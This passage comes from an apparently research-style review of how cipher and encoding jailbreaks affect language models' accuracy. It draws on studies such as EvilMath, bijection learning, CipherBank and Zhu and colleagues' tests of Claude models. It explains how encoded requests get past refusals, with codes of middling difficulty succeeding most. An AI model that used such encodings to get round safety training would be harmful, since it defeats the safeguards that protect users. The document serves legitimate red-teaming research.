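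Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic, and trained others further on examples of refusals. For Claude, they relied on its existing safety training and changed the questions. They used GPT-4o to reword ordinary mathematics questions to involve bombs or drug trafficking, with the same numbers and the same answer, and called the result EvilMath. The models then refused between 70% and almost 100% of the mathematics questions, depending on the model and the method.

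Rewording a problem can make it harder even when the model has no reason to refuse. To control for this, Nikolić and colleagues made a parallel set of problems, UnicornMath, about magical creatures, potions and rare gems. These are as unusual in a mathematics problem as the bombs in EvilMath, but they give the model no reason to refuse. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model could solve its UnicornMath counterpart, and they used the UnicornMath answers as the baseline.

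The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy lost, counted only over questions the jailbroken model actually answered:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy on answered questions) / normal accuracy

"Answered" here means the model gave an answer in the required form, right or wrong. (The paper at one point describes a jailbreak as successful only when the answer is correct. That must be a slip, because accuracy on answered questions would then always be 100%.) Nikolić and colleagues left out unanswered questions so that a jailbreak's failure to get past refusals would not look like damage to the model's ability.

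They also checked that the loss did not come from teaching the models to refuse. Cancelling the instruction not to answer was enough to return accuracy to normal. The smallest Llama scored 84% to 85% on unrelated questions in the humanities and social sciences both before and after the change.

The jailbreak tax ranged from almost nothing to about 92% on school mathematics, and reached 26% for Claude on EvilMath. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, whereas Souly and colleagues had reported one. The studies used different jailbreaks and tests, so each result could be right for the ones it covered. But Nikolić and colleagues counted only properly formatted answers as successes, so gibberish was not mistaken for willingness to answer. This gives some reason to suspect that searching for refusal phrases had exaggerated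 the pattern Souly and colleagues reported.

None of the eight attacks in this study used a cipher. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. The paper's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much an encoding degrades a model's answers, but its definition can apply to any method of disguising a request.

### Relative degradation

Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a different definition in May 2026. Relative degradation is the share of normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak, counted over all questions:

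relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak / normal accuracy)

A question the model fails to answer counts as wrong. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 harmless questions right. When the same questions are written in a cipher, it answers only 50, 36 of them correctly, and replies to the rest with refusals or gibberish. Its accuracy is then 36%, but it would be 72% if only the answered questions were counted.

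Among the answered questions its accuracy is 36 out of 50, or 72%, so the jailbreak tax is (80 − 72) / 80 = 10%. Over all the questions its accuracy is 36%, so the relative degradation is 1 − 36/80 = 55%. Both figures describe the same replies. If the model answers a share *q* of the questions, the two are connected by:

relative degradation = 1 − *q* × (1 − jailbreak tax)

The jailbreak tax and relative degradation agree only when the model answers every question. The difference is especially important for ciphers, because a model that cannot read one may give no usable answer. The jailbreak tax leaves out these failures, although they should be counted in a study of ciphers. The questions that remain may also be the short or easy ones that the model managed to decode. Relative degradation includes the failures but also any refusals, so it measures ability well only when the questions are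 harmless enough that the model rarely refuses.

| Measure | Refusal | Gibberish | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Failure | Success | Success |
| StrongREJECT score | Zero | Zero | Can score well if convincing |
| Jailbreak tax | Left out | Left out | Counts as lost accuracy |
| Relative degradation | Counts as lost accuracy | Counts as lost accuracy | Counts as lost accuracy |

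#### What Zhu and colleagues tested

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most came from experienced testers trying to break deployed safeguards, and the others from published research. They applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond, which has very difficult science questions at graduate level;
- the biology part of WMDP;
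- ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures;
- CloningScenarios, on multi-step problems in DNA cloning;
- the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

They describe all five as biology benchmarks, though GPQA Diamond also covers physics and chemistry.

They tested five Claude models: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. They ran the newest, Opus 4.6, both normally and with its extended reasoning set to the maximum, which makes six configurations. With 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, that gives 840 combinations.

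For each combination, the researchers asked the questions in ten formats, which differed in how they told the model to reason and present its answer, and kept the best result. They argued that someone using a jailbreak would look for the wording that worked best, so testing a single fixed format would overstate the loss. No format was the best in more than about a fifth of the combinations, which supports the decision to try several. They also kept the best of ten results for the undisguised questions, so the normal accuracy had the same advantage.

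This design is much broader than the earlier experiments, but it does not isolate the effect of encoding. Going by the paper's catalogue, nine of the 19 cipher jailbreaks also give the model a persona or add instructions to the prompt, so a drop in accuracy under one of these could come from the cipher or from the added text. The averages for each model also include the nine jailbreaks that use no cipher.

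### Allowing for lucky guesses

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 answered 64.6% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% across the 28 jailbreaks. This 25.5-point drop is a relative degradation of 39.5% (25.5 / 64.6).

That figure understates the damage. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would get about 25% right. Its relative degradation under the formula would be only 61%, even though it had lost all its ability. A fairer comparison counts only accuracy above the guessing level. Haiku's margin over 25% fell from 39.6 points to 14.1, a loss of about 64%.

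The correction for guessing is this report's addition, as Zhu and colleagues report only the uncorrected loss. It assumes that the model either can answer a question or picks an answer at random. On that assumption, Haiku could normally answer 53% of the questions without guessing, but 19% under the jailbreaks.

The correction for guessing is approximate, because a model may rule out two options and guess between the others, or give no answer, which scores zero instead of 25%. If missing answers were common, the correction would exaggerate the loss. Choosing the best of ten formats makes it understate the loss, because the best of ten sets of guesses will usually score above 25%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and if the guesses in each format were independent, the best set would average about 30%. Using that as the floor would raise Haiku's estimated loss from 64% to about 73%. The 64%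 figure is still a better estimate of Haiku's loss than 39.5%.

The correction matters much less for a model that stays far above the guessing level. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning fell from 92.4% to 87.3% on the same benchmark, a loss of 5.5% by the original formula and 7.6% after the correction. Uncorrected figures therefore understate the difference between weak and strong models.

### Answer options in plain text

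Multiple-choice questions can also hide a loss in a way that subtracting the guessing level does not correct. In half of the formats Zhu and colleagues used, the model first receives the disguised question and reasons about it. A second message then lists the answers in ordinary English and asks for a letter. The other formats put the request for an answer at the end of the first message.

The paper illustrates the procedure with a question asking which enzyme unwinds DNA. The question is in Base64, but the options (ligase, helicase, polymerase and primase) are in plain text. A model that decoded only "unwinds" could recognise helicase in the list, but might not be able to produce the name without any options. The list also reveals the subject, which helps a model correct words it has misread.

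When a four-option multiple-choice test encodes the question but leaves the options in plain text, a correct answer does not prove that the model decoded the question. The model may have recovered a few words and chosen the most plausible option. It would then score well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though it could not really read the cipher. A stricter test would encode the options too, or leave them out and ask for a written answer.

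The required answer is also very short. A model can give the right letter even if it would garble a long explanation in cipher, so these scores are a poor measure of how well it writes in the encoding. Such errors would matter more for open-ended requests, where the answer may run to several paragraphs and one wrong number can spoil it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful requests and assumed the losses would carry over.

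## How decoding errors grow with the difficulty of the encoding

A language model can decode a message by recalling how common words look in the encoding, but this works only if the encoding appeared often in the training text. It can also apply the encoding's rule to one letter at a time. This works for any encoding whose rule the model has learned, but each letter is another chance to make a mistake, so the risk of misreading grows with the length of the text and the number of steps per letter.

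### Recall and letter-by-letter work

Shift ciphers can distinguish these two routes because the rule is the same for every shift, but some shifts are far more common on the web than others. People use ROT13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and tutorials on codes tend to use shifts of one or three. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gave GPT-4 harmless sentences in these ciphers, along with the size of the shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Counting along the alphabet would work as well for a shift of two as for one or three, so GPT-4 evidently relied on having seen the common shifts before.

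*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested letter-by-letter decoding by giving GPT-4 seven-letter words in all 25 possible shifts. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it scored zero on most shifts. When it wrote out each decoded letter before giving the word, its average score rose to 32%.

Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. This makes sense if GPT-4 can count in either direction, since moving one letter forward undoes a shift of 25. Decoding a letter with a shift of *n* then takes *n* or 26 − *n* steps, whichever is fewer, and each step can go wrong. Accuracy jumped at 13, even though ROT13 takes 13 steps in either direction, more than any other shift. This suggests that GPT-4 was partly recalling ROT13 and not only counting.

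Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same puzzle with numbers in place of letters. It scored almost perfectly, so the arithmetic was not the problem. When they told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk instead, its accuracy dropped to about where it had been without any written steps, so GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters in order to use them.

### How small errors add up

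Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly with probability *p*, and a mistake in one letter doesn't affect the others. The probability of decoding a message of *n* letters without any mistakes is then *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per letter, the probability for a 100-letter question is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. These questions contain one wrong letter on average, and almost two-thirds of them contain at least one.

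| Accuracy per letter | 25 letters intact | 100 letters intact | 500 letters intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A small change in per-letter accuracy can therefore look like a sudden gain or loss of ability. A model whose per-letter accuracy improves from 95% to 99.9% goes from almost never decoding a 100-letter question perfectly to doing so about nine times out of ten.

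Real errors are correlated, though. A model that has one letter of the code wrong will get that letter wrong every time, so its mistakes are concentrated in some messages and absent from others. A model that averages one mistake per 100 letters would still get 90% of messages entirely right if all its mistakes fell in the other 10%.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough check on the calculation. The benchmark uses nine ciphers to encrypt 262 invented records, such as a sentence giving someone's name and passport number. Models had to infer each cipher's rule from three solved examples and then decode a new text without a single wrong character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 45%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 41%. GPT-4o scored 9% or less.

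Most models did worse on longer texts. o1 scored 47.6% on the short texts, which averaged 70 characters, and 34.4% on the long ones, which averaged 182. If all its failures had come from independent errors on single characters, the short-text score would imply about 99% accuracy per character and a long-text score of only 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely declined, from 48.7% to 47.9%. Many of the failures must therefore have had little to do with length. Most likely, the model never worked out the encoding rule, which would make it fail on short and long texts alike. Claude decoded 83% of the ROT13 texts but only 2% of those in the Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to change the shift from letter to letter.

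Li and colleagues tested this by telling the models which cipher had been used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason before it answers, scored 32 points higher, so much of its difficulty had been in identifying the cipher. Claude gained only five points, which suggests that most of its remaining errors came from finding a key or applying a rule it had already recognised. A disguised request normally uses a public encoding or comes with an explanation, so the original scores understate how well these models would read one.

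The benchmark also showed that a cipher can be easy for people but hard for models. One of its nine ciphers swaps neighbouring characters, so that "cactus" becomes "actcsu". o1 decoded only 32% of these texts, Claude 7%, and every other model less than 3%. Tokenization may again be the cause, since tokens don't show which letters are next to each other.

These models are now well behind the best, but their scores are still useful for showing where decoding goes wrong.

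### How context repairs errors, and causes them

A message can be understood even if it contains a few errors. "Which citw is farthrr south, Lima or Quito?" has two wrong letters, but its meaning is still clear. Models correct such errors too, because they learned to predict text and some readings are much more probable than others.

*Embers of Autoregression* explains this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence against prior expectations:

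P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a possible message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely that message is as ordinary writing. If a model knew the rule perfectly, only the correct message would fit, so the second factor would make no difference. When a model knows the rule imperfectly, several messages seem to fit, and it tends to choose the most ordinary one.

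GPT-4's results fit this account. It correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences written in ROT13, but only 13% of odd ones. Data from Prabhakar and colleagues show the repairs directly. For each shift, they compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down with its final answer, using 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings.

| Shift and type of word | Every letter right | Final answer right | Errors repaired |
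|---|---|---|---|
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 of 84 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 of 84 |
| 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 of 74 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 of 79 |

With a shift of 13 (ROT13), GPT-4 wrote out the letters equally well for common words and nonsense, but gave the right final answer almost three times as often for common words. It also repaired 19 of the nonsense strings in ROT13 but only one with a shift of four, so familiarity with ordinary words isn't the whole explanation. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could fall back on its memory of ROT13 when its written steps failed.

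The same tendency turns correct readings into wrong answers. With a shift of four, GPT-4 spelled out 21 of the nonsense strings perfectly and then gave a wrong answer for 14 of them. *Embers of Autoregression* provoked such mistakes by changing one word in an ordinary sentence before encoding it. GPT-4 produced the expected sentence more often than the encoded one. It decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with otters as a plan to collaborate with others.

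Context therefore helps a reader guess words like "the" or "because", but not a surname, a dose or a date, which matter more. Li and colleagues found that models often got names wrong and sometimes replaced words with synonyms, evidently after decoding part of the text and guessing the rest. When they added noise to 40 highly predictable texts to make guessing harder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25% and that of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, fell from 24% to 6%. Scores also dropped when the cipher changed digits as well as letters.

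A model that can hardly read a cipher writes the text it expects instead of decoding what is there. With a shift of ten, GPT-4's answers needed an average of 68 single-character corrections, compared with three for ROT13. One sentence about a doctor of humanities came out as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. In other cases, words from the instructions appeared in the answer, and a sentence about a "decision" became one about a "decryption".

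#### Scoring a partly decoded text

Repairs and near misses make decoding hard to score. Exact matching is too strict, as GPT-4o mini's small copying mistakes showed, but character-by-character similarity is too lenient. If "Do not water the cactus" comes out as "Do now water the cactus", 22 of the 23 characters are right, giving a similarity of 0.96, but the advice is the opposite. Maskey and colleagues found that even gibberish scored about 0.18 on character similarity and 0.82 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. A similarity of 0.3 may therefore reflect almost no understanding. Asking the model a question it can answer only if it has understood the text is more informative.

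### Models that reason before answering

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to work through a problem in a long hidden text before replying, which helped with letter-by-letter decoding. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the *Embers* experiments in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. GPT-4 had done much better with common shifts than with rare ones, but o1 did about equally well with the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12, as long as the decoded sentences were ordinary.

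The gap returned with less predictable sentences. o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. Training a model to reason reduced its dependence on familiar ciphers and sentences but did not remove it.

The length of o1's hidden reasoning provided a second measure of difficulty. Users could not read the reasoning, but OpenAI reported how many tokens it used. o1 used far more tokens for the rare shift than for the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. An encoding may therefore require extra work from a strong model before it reduces the model's accuracy, and accuracy scores alone would not show this. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models might overcome the remaining weakness with components that don't rely on probability, such as a module that runs code. A short program can decode Base64 without error, so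 the error calculation no longer applies to a model that can run one.

### Invented codes of adjustable difficulty

Well-known ciphers make difficulty hard to measure because a model may have memorised some of them. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) avoided this problem by generating codes at random. Each code replaced letters with other letters, numbers or tokens, and the model had to learn it from examples in the prompt. A code could be made harder by changing more of the alphabet or by using longer replacements.

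Text is harder to decode when the code changes more letters. If a code changes only "i" to "q", the question about Lima and Quito begins "Whqch cqty qs farther south", and the unchanged letters make most of the words recognizable. As more letters change, the model has less context for correcting errors and more substitutions to track. Longer replacements also increase the amount of text it has to process and write.

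To measure the effect on ability, Huang and colleagues translated harmless MMLU questions into the codes. They included ten example questions with correct answers, and labelled the options with symbols instead of the letters A to D because the code might have changed the letters. They tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Every model's score fell steadily as the code changed more letters and as the replacements grew longer. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest Claude model available at the time, lost its ability to answer the questions in the hardest codes.

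This test changed the difficulty but kept the questions and the type of code the same, so it is better evidence than a comparison between, say, Morse code and Atbash, which differ in many ways at once. But it can't separate the effect of difficulty on reading from its effects on writing and reasoning, because the model had to do all three in the code.

#### Three kinds of failure

Huang and colleagues also sorted the failed replies to forbidden requests from two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They used GPT-4o mini to check each reply for three problems:

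- **Incoherent:** the reply was a jumble, often one word or phrase repeated over and over.
- **Unhelpful:** the reply was short and empty, typically repeating the request and asking how the model could help.
- **Refusal:** the reply opened with a stock apology and declined.

Most failures with easy codes were refusals. As the codes got harder, refusals fell to zero while incoherent and unhelpful replies became more common. This happened because the models could no longer read the requests well enough to recognise what they should refuse, or write well enough to answer.

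#### Why the middle of the range defeats refusals most often

In most of the model families they tested, Huang and colleagues got harmful answers most often from codes of intermediate difficulty. The attack success rate is *r*(1 − *s*), where *r* is the share of requests the model can read and *s* is the share of those it refuses. The rate is low for very hard codes because *r* is small, and low for codes close to plain English because *s* is large. At intermediate difficulty, the model can still read many requests but no longer reliably refuses them. A stronger model can read harder codes, so its attack success rate peaks at a higher difficulty.

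As an encoding gets harder, models stop refusing requests before they lose the ability to read them. There are two explanations for this. One is mismatched generalization, in which text in an invented code looks too different from the examples used in safety training to trigger a refusal. Huang and colleagues prefer the other, which they call computational overload. They argue that a model has to translate the request, work out an answer and judge whether the request is safe all at once, and that a demanding code leaves too little capacity to judge safety.

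The fall in MMLU scores is consistent with overload, since it shows that the codes weaken other abilities too. But misreading alone would also lower those scores, and both explanations predict a peak in the middle. A better test would look only at requests that the model had decoded perfectly. If the model still refused fewer of them as the code became harder, misreading could not be the reason. That result would still not prove overload, because harder codes also look less like the safety examples, which could also reduce refusals.

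Whichever explanation is right, the codes that most often got past a model's refusals were hard enough to lower that model's MMLU score. For a given model, codes that drew fewer refusals also tended to produce poorer answers over part of the range of difficulty.

### What predicts the loss in newer models

Zhu and colleagues examined the same question in 2026 with much stronger models and a more varied set of disguises. They found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy, so differences in decoding statistically account for about 63% of the variation in accuracy (0.793² ≈ 0.63). Some of this correlation may arise because stronger models are likely to be better at both decoding and science.

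Other results support the view that weak models fail mainly because they misread the question. Haiku 4.5 lost between 30% and 40% of its normal accuracy on all five benchmarks, whether the questions required long reasoning or mostly recall. We would expect such similar losses if the model often failed to decode the question.

#### Longer inputs, larger losses

The researchers then found that the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the question was a good predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation, written *ρ* (rho), compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match exactly. Between added length and relative degradation, it was 0.69. It was 0.59 among the 19 jailbreaks that used ciphers and 0.72 among the nine that did not, so the result did not simply reflect a difference between the two groups.

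The relationship was strongest on GPQA Diamond, at 0.85, and weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41. Zhu and colleagues point out that the cloning questions are already very long. The median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond. Once an input is that long, adding more may make little difference.

Added length is a plausible measure of difficulty because, as in the error calculation, more text means more chances for mistakes. But length also depends on other features of the jailbreak. Elaborate ciphers need longer instructions, and some jailbreaks added a role for the model to play. The correlation therefore does not show that length itself causes the loss.

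#### Unusual text is not necessarily hard text

Zhu and colleagues found no clear evidence for an alternative explanation, that models struggle with disguised text because it looks so unlike normal writing. They tested this using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, token by token. The correlation between a jailbreak's perplexity and the losses it caused was −0.25, which is within the range of chance, and 0.13 after allowing for the number of tokens. With only 28 jailbreaks, the 95% interval around 0.13 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

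This is compatible with the earlier finding that GPT-4 read common shifts far better than rare ones, because the two studies measured different things. Perplexity depends on the surface of the text, whereas the shift-cipher experiments varied how familiar the model was with the rule. If a code replaces every letter with its own rare symbol, the text soon becomes predictable because the same few symbols keep recurring, even if the model was never trained on the code. Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that added the most tokens often had low perplexity for this reason. Base64, by contrast, looks almost random, but models have been trained on a great deal of it.

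Familiarity can also matter more than length. Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the performance of the most capable Claude models, even though Morse code makes a text several times longer in tokens. A handful of schemes still substantially reduced every model's performance, including one that hides each character in a sequence of numbers that the model must do arithmetic to decode. Models have no large body of web examples of these schemes to learn from, and each character takes several steps. The same combination of an unfamiliar rule and many operations had caused GPT-4 to fail on much simpler ciphers.

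### Solving a cipher and reading one

In the autumn of 2026, AI models began solving historical ciphers that had gone unread for centuries. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and the model deciphered it in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that Church supplied only a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, so the model also had to transcribe the marks.

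Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people using AI had also cracked most of those since mid-September. As recently as March, *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages, had reported a very different result. It scrambled the alphabets of several languages and asked a model to identify the language, work out the cipher and translate the text. The model consistently mistook Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. It had only a prompt to work from, whereas GPT-6 Astra had hours, but the models and texts also differed, so the extra time may not fully explain the better result.

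Code-breaking on this scale doesn't show that the best models can read every encoding reliably, because solving a cipher is a different task from reading one. A solver starts without the key and can try one possibility after another, discarding each that produces nonsense. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence". A model answering an encoded question usually has the rule already, because it is public or explained in the prompt, but it has to apply the rule accurately and then answer the question, all within a single reply.

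A longer text helps the solver but gives the reader more letters to get right. It helps the solver because repeated symbols give more clues to the right key, and a wrong key is very unlikely to turn two dozen lines of symbols into sensible French. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data.

The solver of a historical cipher can also tolerate mistakes that would spoil the answer to an encoded question. Once most of a letter makes sense, a person or a model can recheck the doubtful words, as Church did when he spent several evenings on the result and then consulted Tomokiyo. But someone who asks an encoded question may never learn that the model misread a number in it.

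Scores on code-breaking tests are a poor guide to how fluently a model reads encoded text. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five leading models on 191 tasks that involved attacking real encryption methods, most of them from competitions run by the US standards agency NIST. The models solved a large majority of the easier tasks, and their failures came more often from faulty implementation than from faulty analysis. They succeeded much less often on the harder tasks, though Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a new way to recover the secret key of an encryption scheme called SpoC. Such attacks require mathematical insight and working code, neither of which a model needs to read a question in Morse code.

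The historical ciphers show that a model can now decode an unfamiliar code if it can put enough effort into it. A model that reasons at length before replying has some of the solver's advantages, because it can write out the decoded question, find a word that makes no sense and try again. It still has to work out the answer after it has recovered the question.

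## How much reasoning survives once the text is decoded

A model that decodes a question correctly may still give a worse answer than it would to the plain version. How much worse depends on what the question asks for and on whether the model can reason in ordinary language after decoding it.

### Recall, reasoning and working in code

Encoding should reduce accuracy least on questions that only require recalling a fact. If a user asks for the capital of Peru in ROT13, a model that decodes only "capital" and "Peru" can still answer. Recall takes one step, so almost all the lost accuracy should come from questions the model could not read.

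Reasoning in plain language after decoding should suffer more. Suppose the ROT13 text reads, "A bus leaves at twenty to ten and the journey takes three hours and thirty-five minutes. When does it arrive?" The model needs both times exactly, and if it misread "thirty-five" as "thirty-nine", nothing else in the sentence would show the mistake. It then has to add the times, and an error at any point makes the answer wrong.

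Reasoning should degrade most when the model has to do it in the cipher itself. The model has to write each intermediate result in ROT13 and read it back correctly before taking the next step, through to a final answer such as "dhnegre cnfg bar" ("quarter past one"). Pretraining text contains a great deal of worked reasoning in English but hardly any in ROT13, so the model has had few examples to learn from. Reasoning should degrade less if only the reply has to be in cipher, because the model can then reason in English and encode a few words at the end.

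Small losses in accuracy compound across reasoning steps, as they do across letters in decoding. A model that gets each of eight steps right 98% of the time will get the whole chain right about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). If working in a cipher lowers its accuracy per step to 93%, that figure drops to 56%, while its accuracy on a one-step question falls by only five points. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes, so a model that checks its work should do better. The three tasks also only tend to follow this order. Recalling a fact about someone with a rare surname may be harder than adding two small numbers, because context can't repair a garbled surname.

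There is some evidence that models decode text and answer the question in separate steps. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoX*, encoded a few words in harmless questions and examined the internal states of several small Llama and Qwen models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which words the model would predict from each layer's internal state. Predictions of the decoded words tended to peak in earlier layers than predictions of the answer. Since the number of layers is fixed, a model that answers immediately may have fewer left for the question after decoding.

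Shi and colleagues also tested whether models did better when they decoded the text in one turn and answered in the next, rather than doing both in a single turn. Accuracy was generally higher with two turns, so combining the tasks seems to reduce accuracy beyond the effect of decoding errors alone.

### What the Claude models kept

Zhu and colleagues made the broadest measurements, testing 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak, then the average across all 28.

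| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP biology | 82.2 → 55.1 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.9 → 32.7 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Mean relative loss | 33.1% | 11.8% | 7.7% |

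Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the strongest configuration, lost about 8%. Without CloningScenarios, Opus 4.6 would have lost only 3.5%.

These averages combine 19 cipher attacks with nine others, and the two groups behaved differently. Losses from the attacks without ciphers dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, and stayed in single digits from there. Losses from the complex ciphers shrank more gradually. The strongest configuration's average loss under ciphers alone is therefore probably higher than its overall 7.7%. If the other nine attacks caused no loss, the cipher average would be about 11% (7.7 × 28 / 19).

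Losses also varied widely between jailbreaks, so the average is not a typical loss. When Zhu and colleagues ranked each model's jailbreaks from least to most damaging, the losses stayed close to zero at first and then climbed steeply. The climb began later in the ranking for stronger models. On four of the five benchmarks, the losses for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking stayed near zero across almost the whole ranking.

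Some jailbreaks may have lowered scores on ProtocolQA even though the average loss was zero, because gains from other jailbreaks could have cancelled out the drops. This is quite possible when each score is the best of ten formats.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning shows most clearly what reasoning contributes. Without extended reasoning, the model lost 11.4% on average and 17.5% on GPQA Diamond. With maximum thinking, the GPQA Diamond loss fell to 5.5%. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the extra work it did before answering. That work could have been more careful decoding, more reasoning about the science, or both.

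A relative loss also doesn't show how good the remaining answers are, because a strong model can lose part of its ability and still answer better than a weaker one. Under the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did on the undisguised questions. On GPQA Diamond, its score of 87.3% was also higher than the 83.3% that Opus 4.5 scored on the undisguised questions.

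### Does reasoning suffer more than recall?

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether the loss grows with the amount of reasoning a question needs. To measure this need, they compared each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when it reasoned first, using the undisguised questions. Reasoning added almost 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only about one point on the biology part of WMDP, so the WMDP biology questions mostly test recall.

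Averaged over the six model configurations, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which depends on reasoning, and by 12.0% on WMDP. Guessing does not explain the difference. Both tests offer four options, so guessing alone would score 25%, and if only accuracy above that level counts, the losses become about 33% and 17%.

The other three benchmarks make the picture less clear. The table lists all five from the smallest loss to the largest.

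| Benchmark | Points gained by reasoning | Median tokens added by a jailbreak | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 1,297 | 11.6% |
| WMDP biology | 1.1 | 1,326 | 12.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 7.5 | 2,054 | 19.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 2,226 | 21.8% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 15,837 | 24.6% |

Models tend to lose more performance on benchmarks that need more reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, the rank correlation between reasoning required and performance lost was 0.90. It was 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and only 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, probably because Haiku so often failed to read the question.

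Five benchmarks are very few for a correlation. Zhu and colleagues give a 4% probability that a correlation of 0.90 would arise by chance, but they use an approximation suited to larger samples. Of the 120 ways to rank five benchmarks, five match the reasoning order at least as closely as the observed ranking does, and another five are at least as close to its reverse, so the exact probability is 10 in 120, or about 8%. The three models with a correlation of 0.90 also faced the same questions and attacks, so their results are not independent. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the published accuracies give a correlation of only 0.60.

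The length of the disguised text fits the losses at least as well as the need for reasoning does. The five benchmarks rank in the same order by median number of added tokens as by mean loss. This match is no more conclusive than the match with reasoning, since it also rests on only five benchmarks, and ProtocolQA and WMDP are practically tied. Because both explanations fit, the results can't show whether GPQA Diamond lost more because its questions need more reasoning or because there was more text to decode.

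Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complex jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small errors build up from one step to the next. They did not test this, and they call the overall pattern suggestive. A researcher could test it directly by encoding one passage and asking two questions about it, one that needs a single fact and one that needs several steps. The model would decode the same text both times, so if encoding reduced accuracy more on one question than on the other, the difference would come from the reasoning.

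#### The exception in the cloning questions

The strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, came close to its normal score on every benchmark except CloningScenarios, where it fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of 24.5%. Opus 4.5 lost only 17.3%.

The relative loss grew partly because the normal score rose so much. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, accuracy went up by 21.2 points on the undisguised questions but only 10.5 points under the jailbreaks.

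The need for reasoning can't fully explain the losses. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 gained 33.3 points from reasoning on both the cloning questions and GPQA Diamond, yet it lost 24.5% on the cloning questions and only 5.5% on GPQA Diamond. The cloning questions are much longer and can include DNA sequences, where context doesn't help correct a misread letter. The experiment also capped the length of replies, so a model that used much of its allowance to decode a long protocol may have had too little left to finish the problem.

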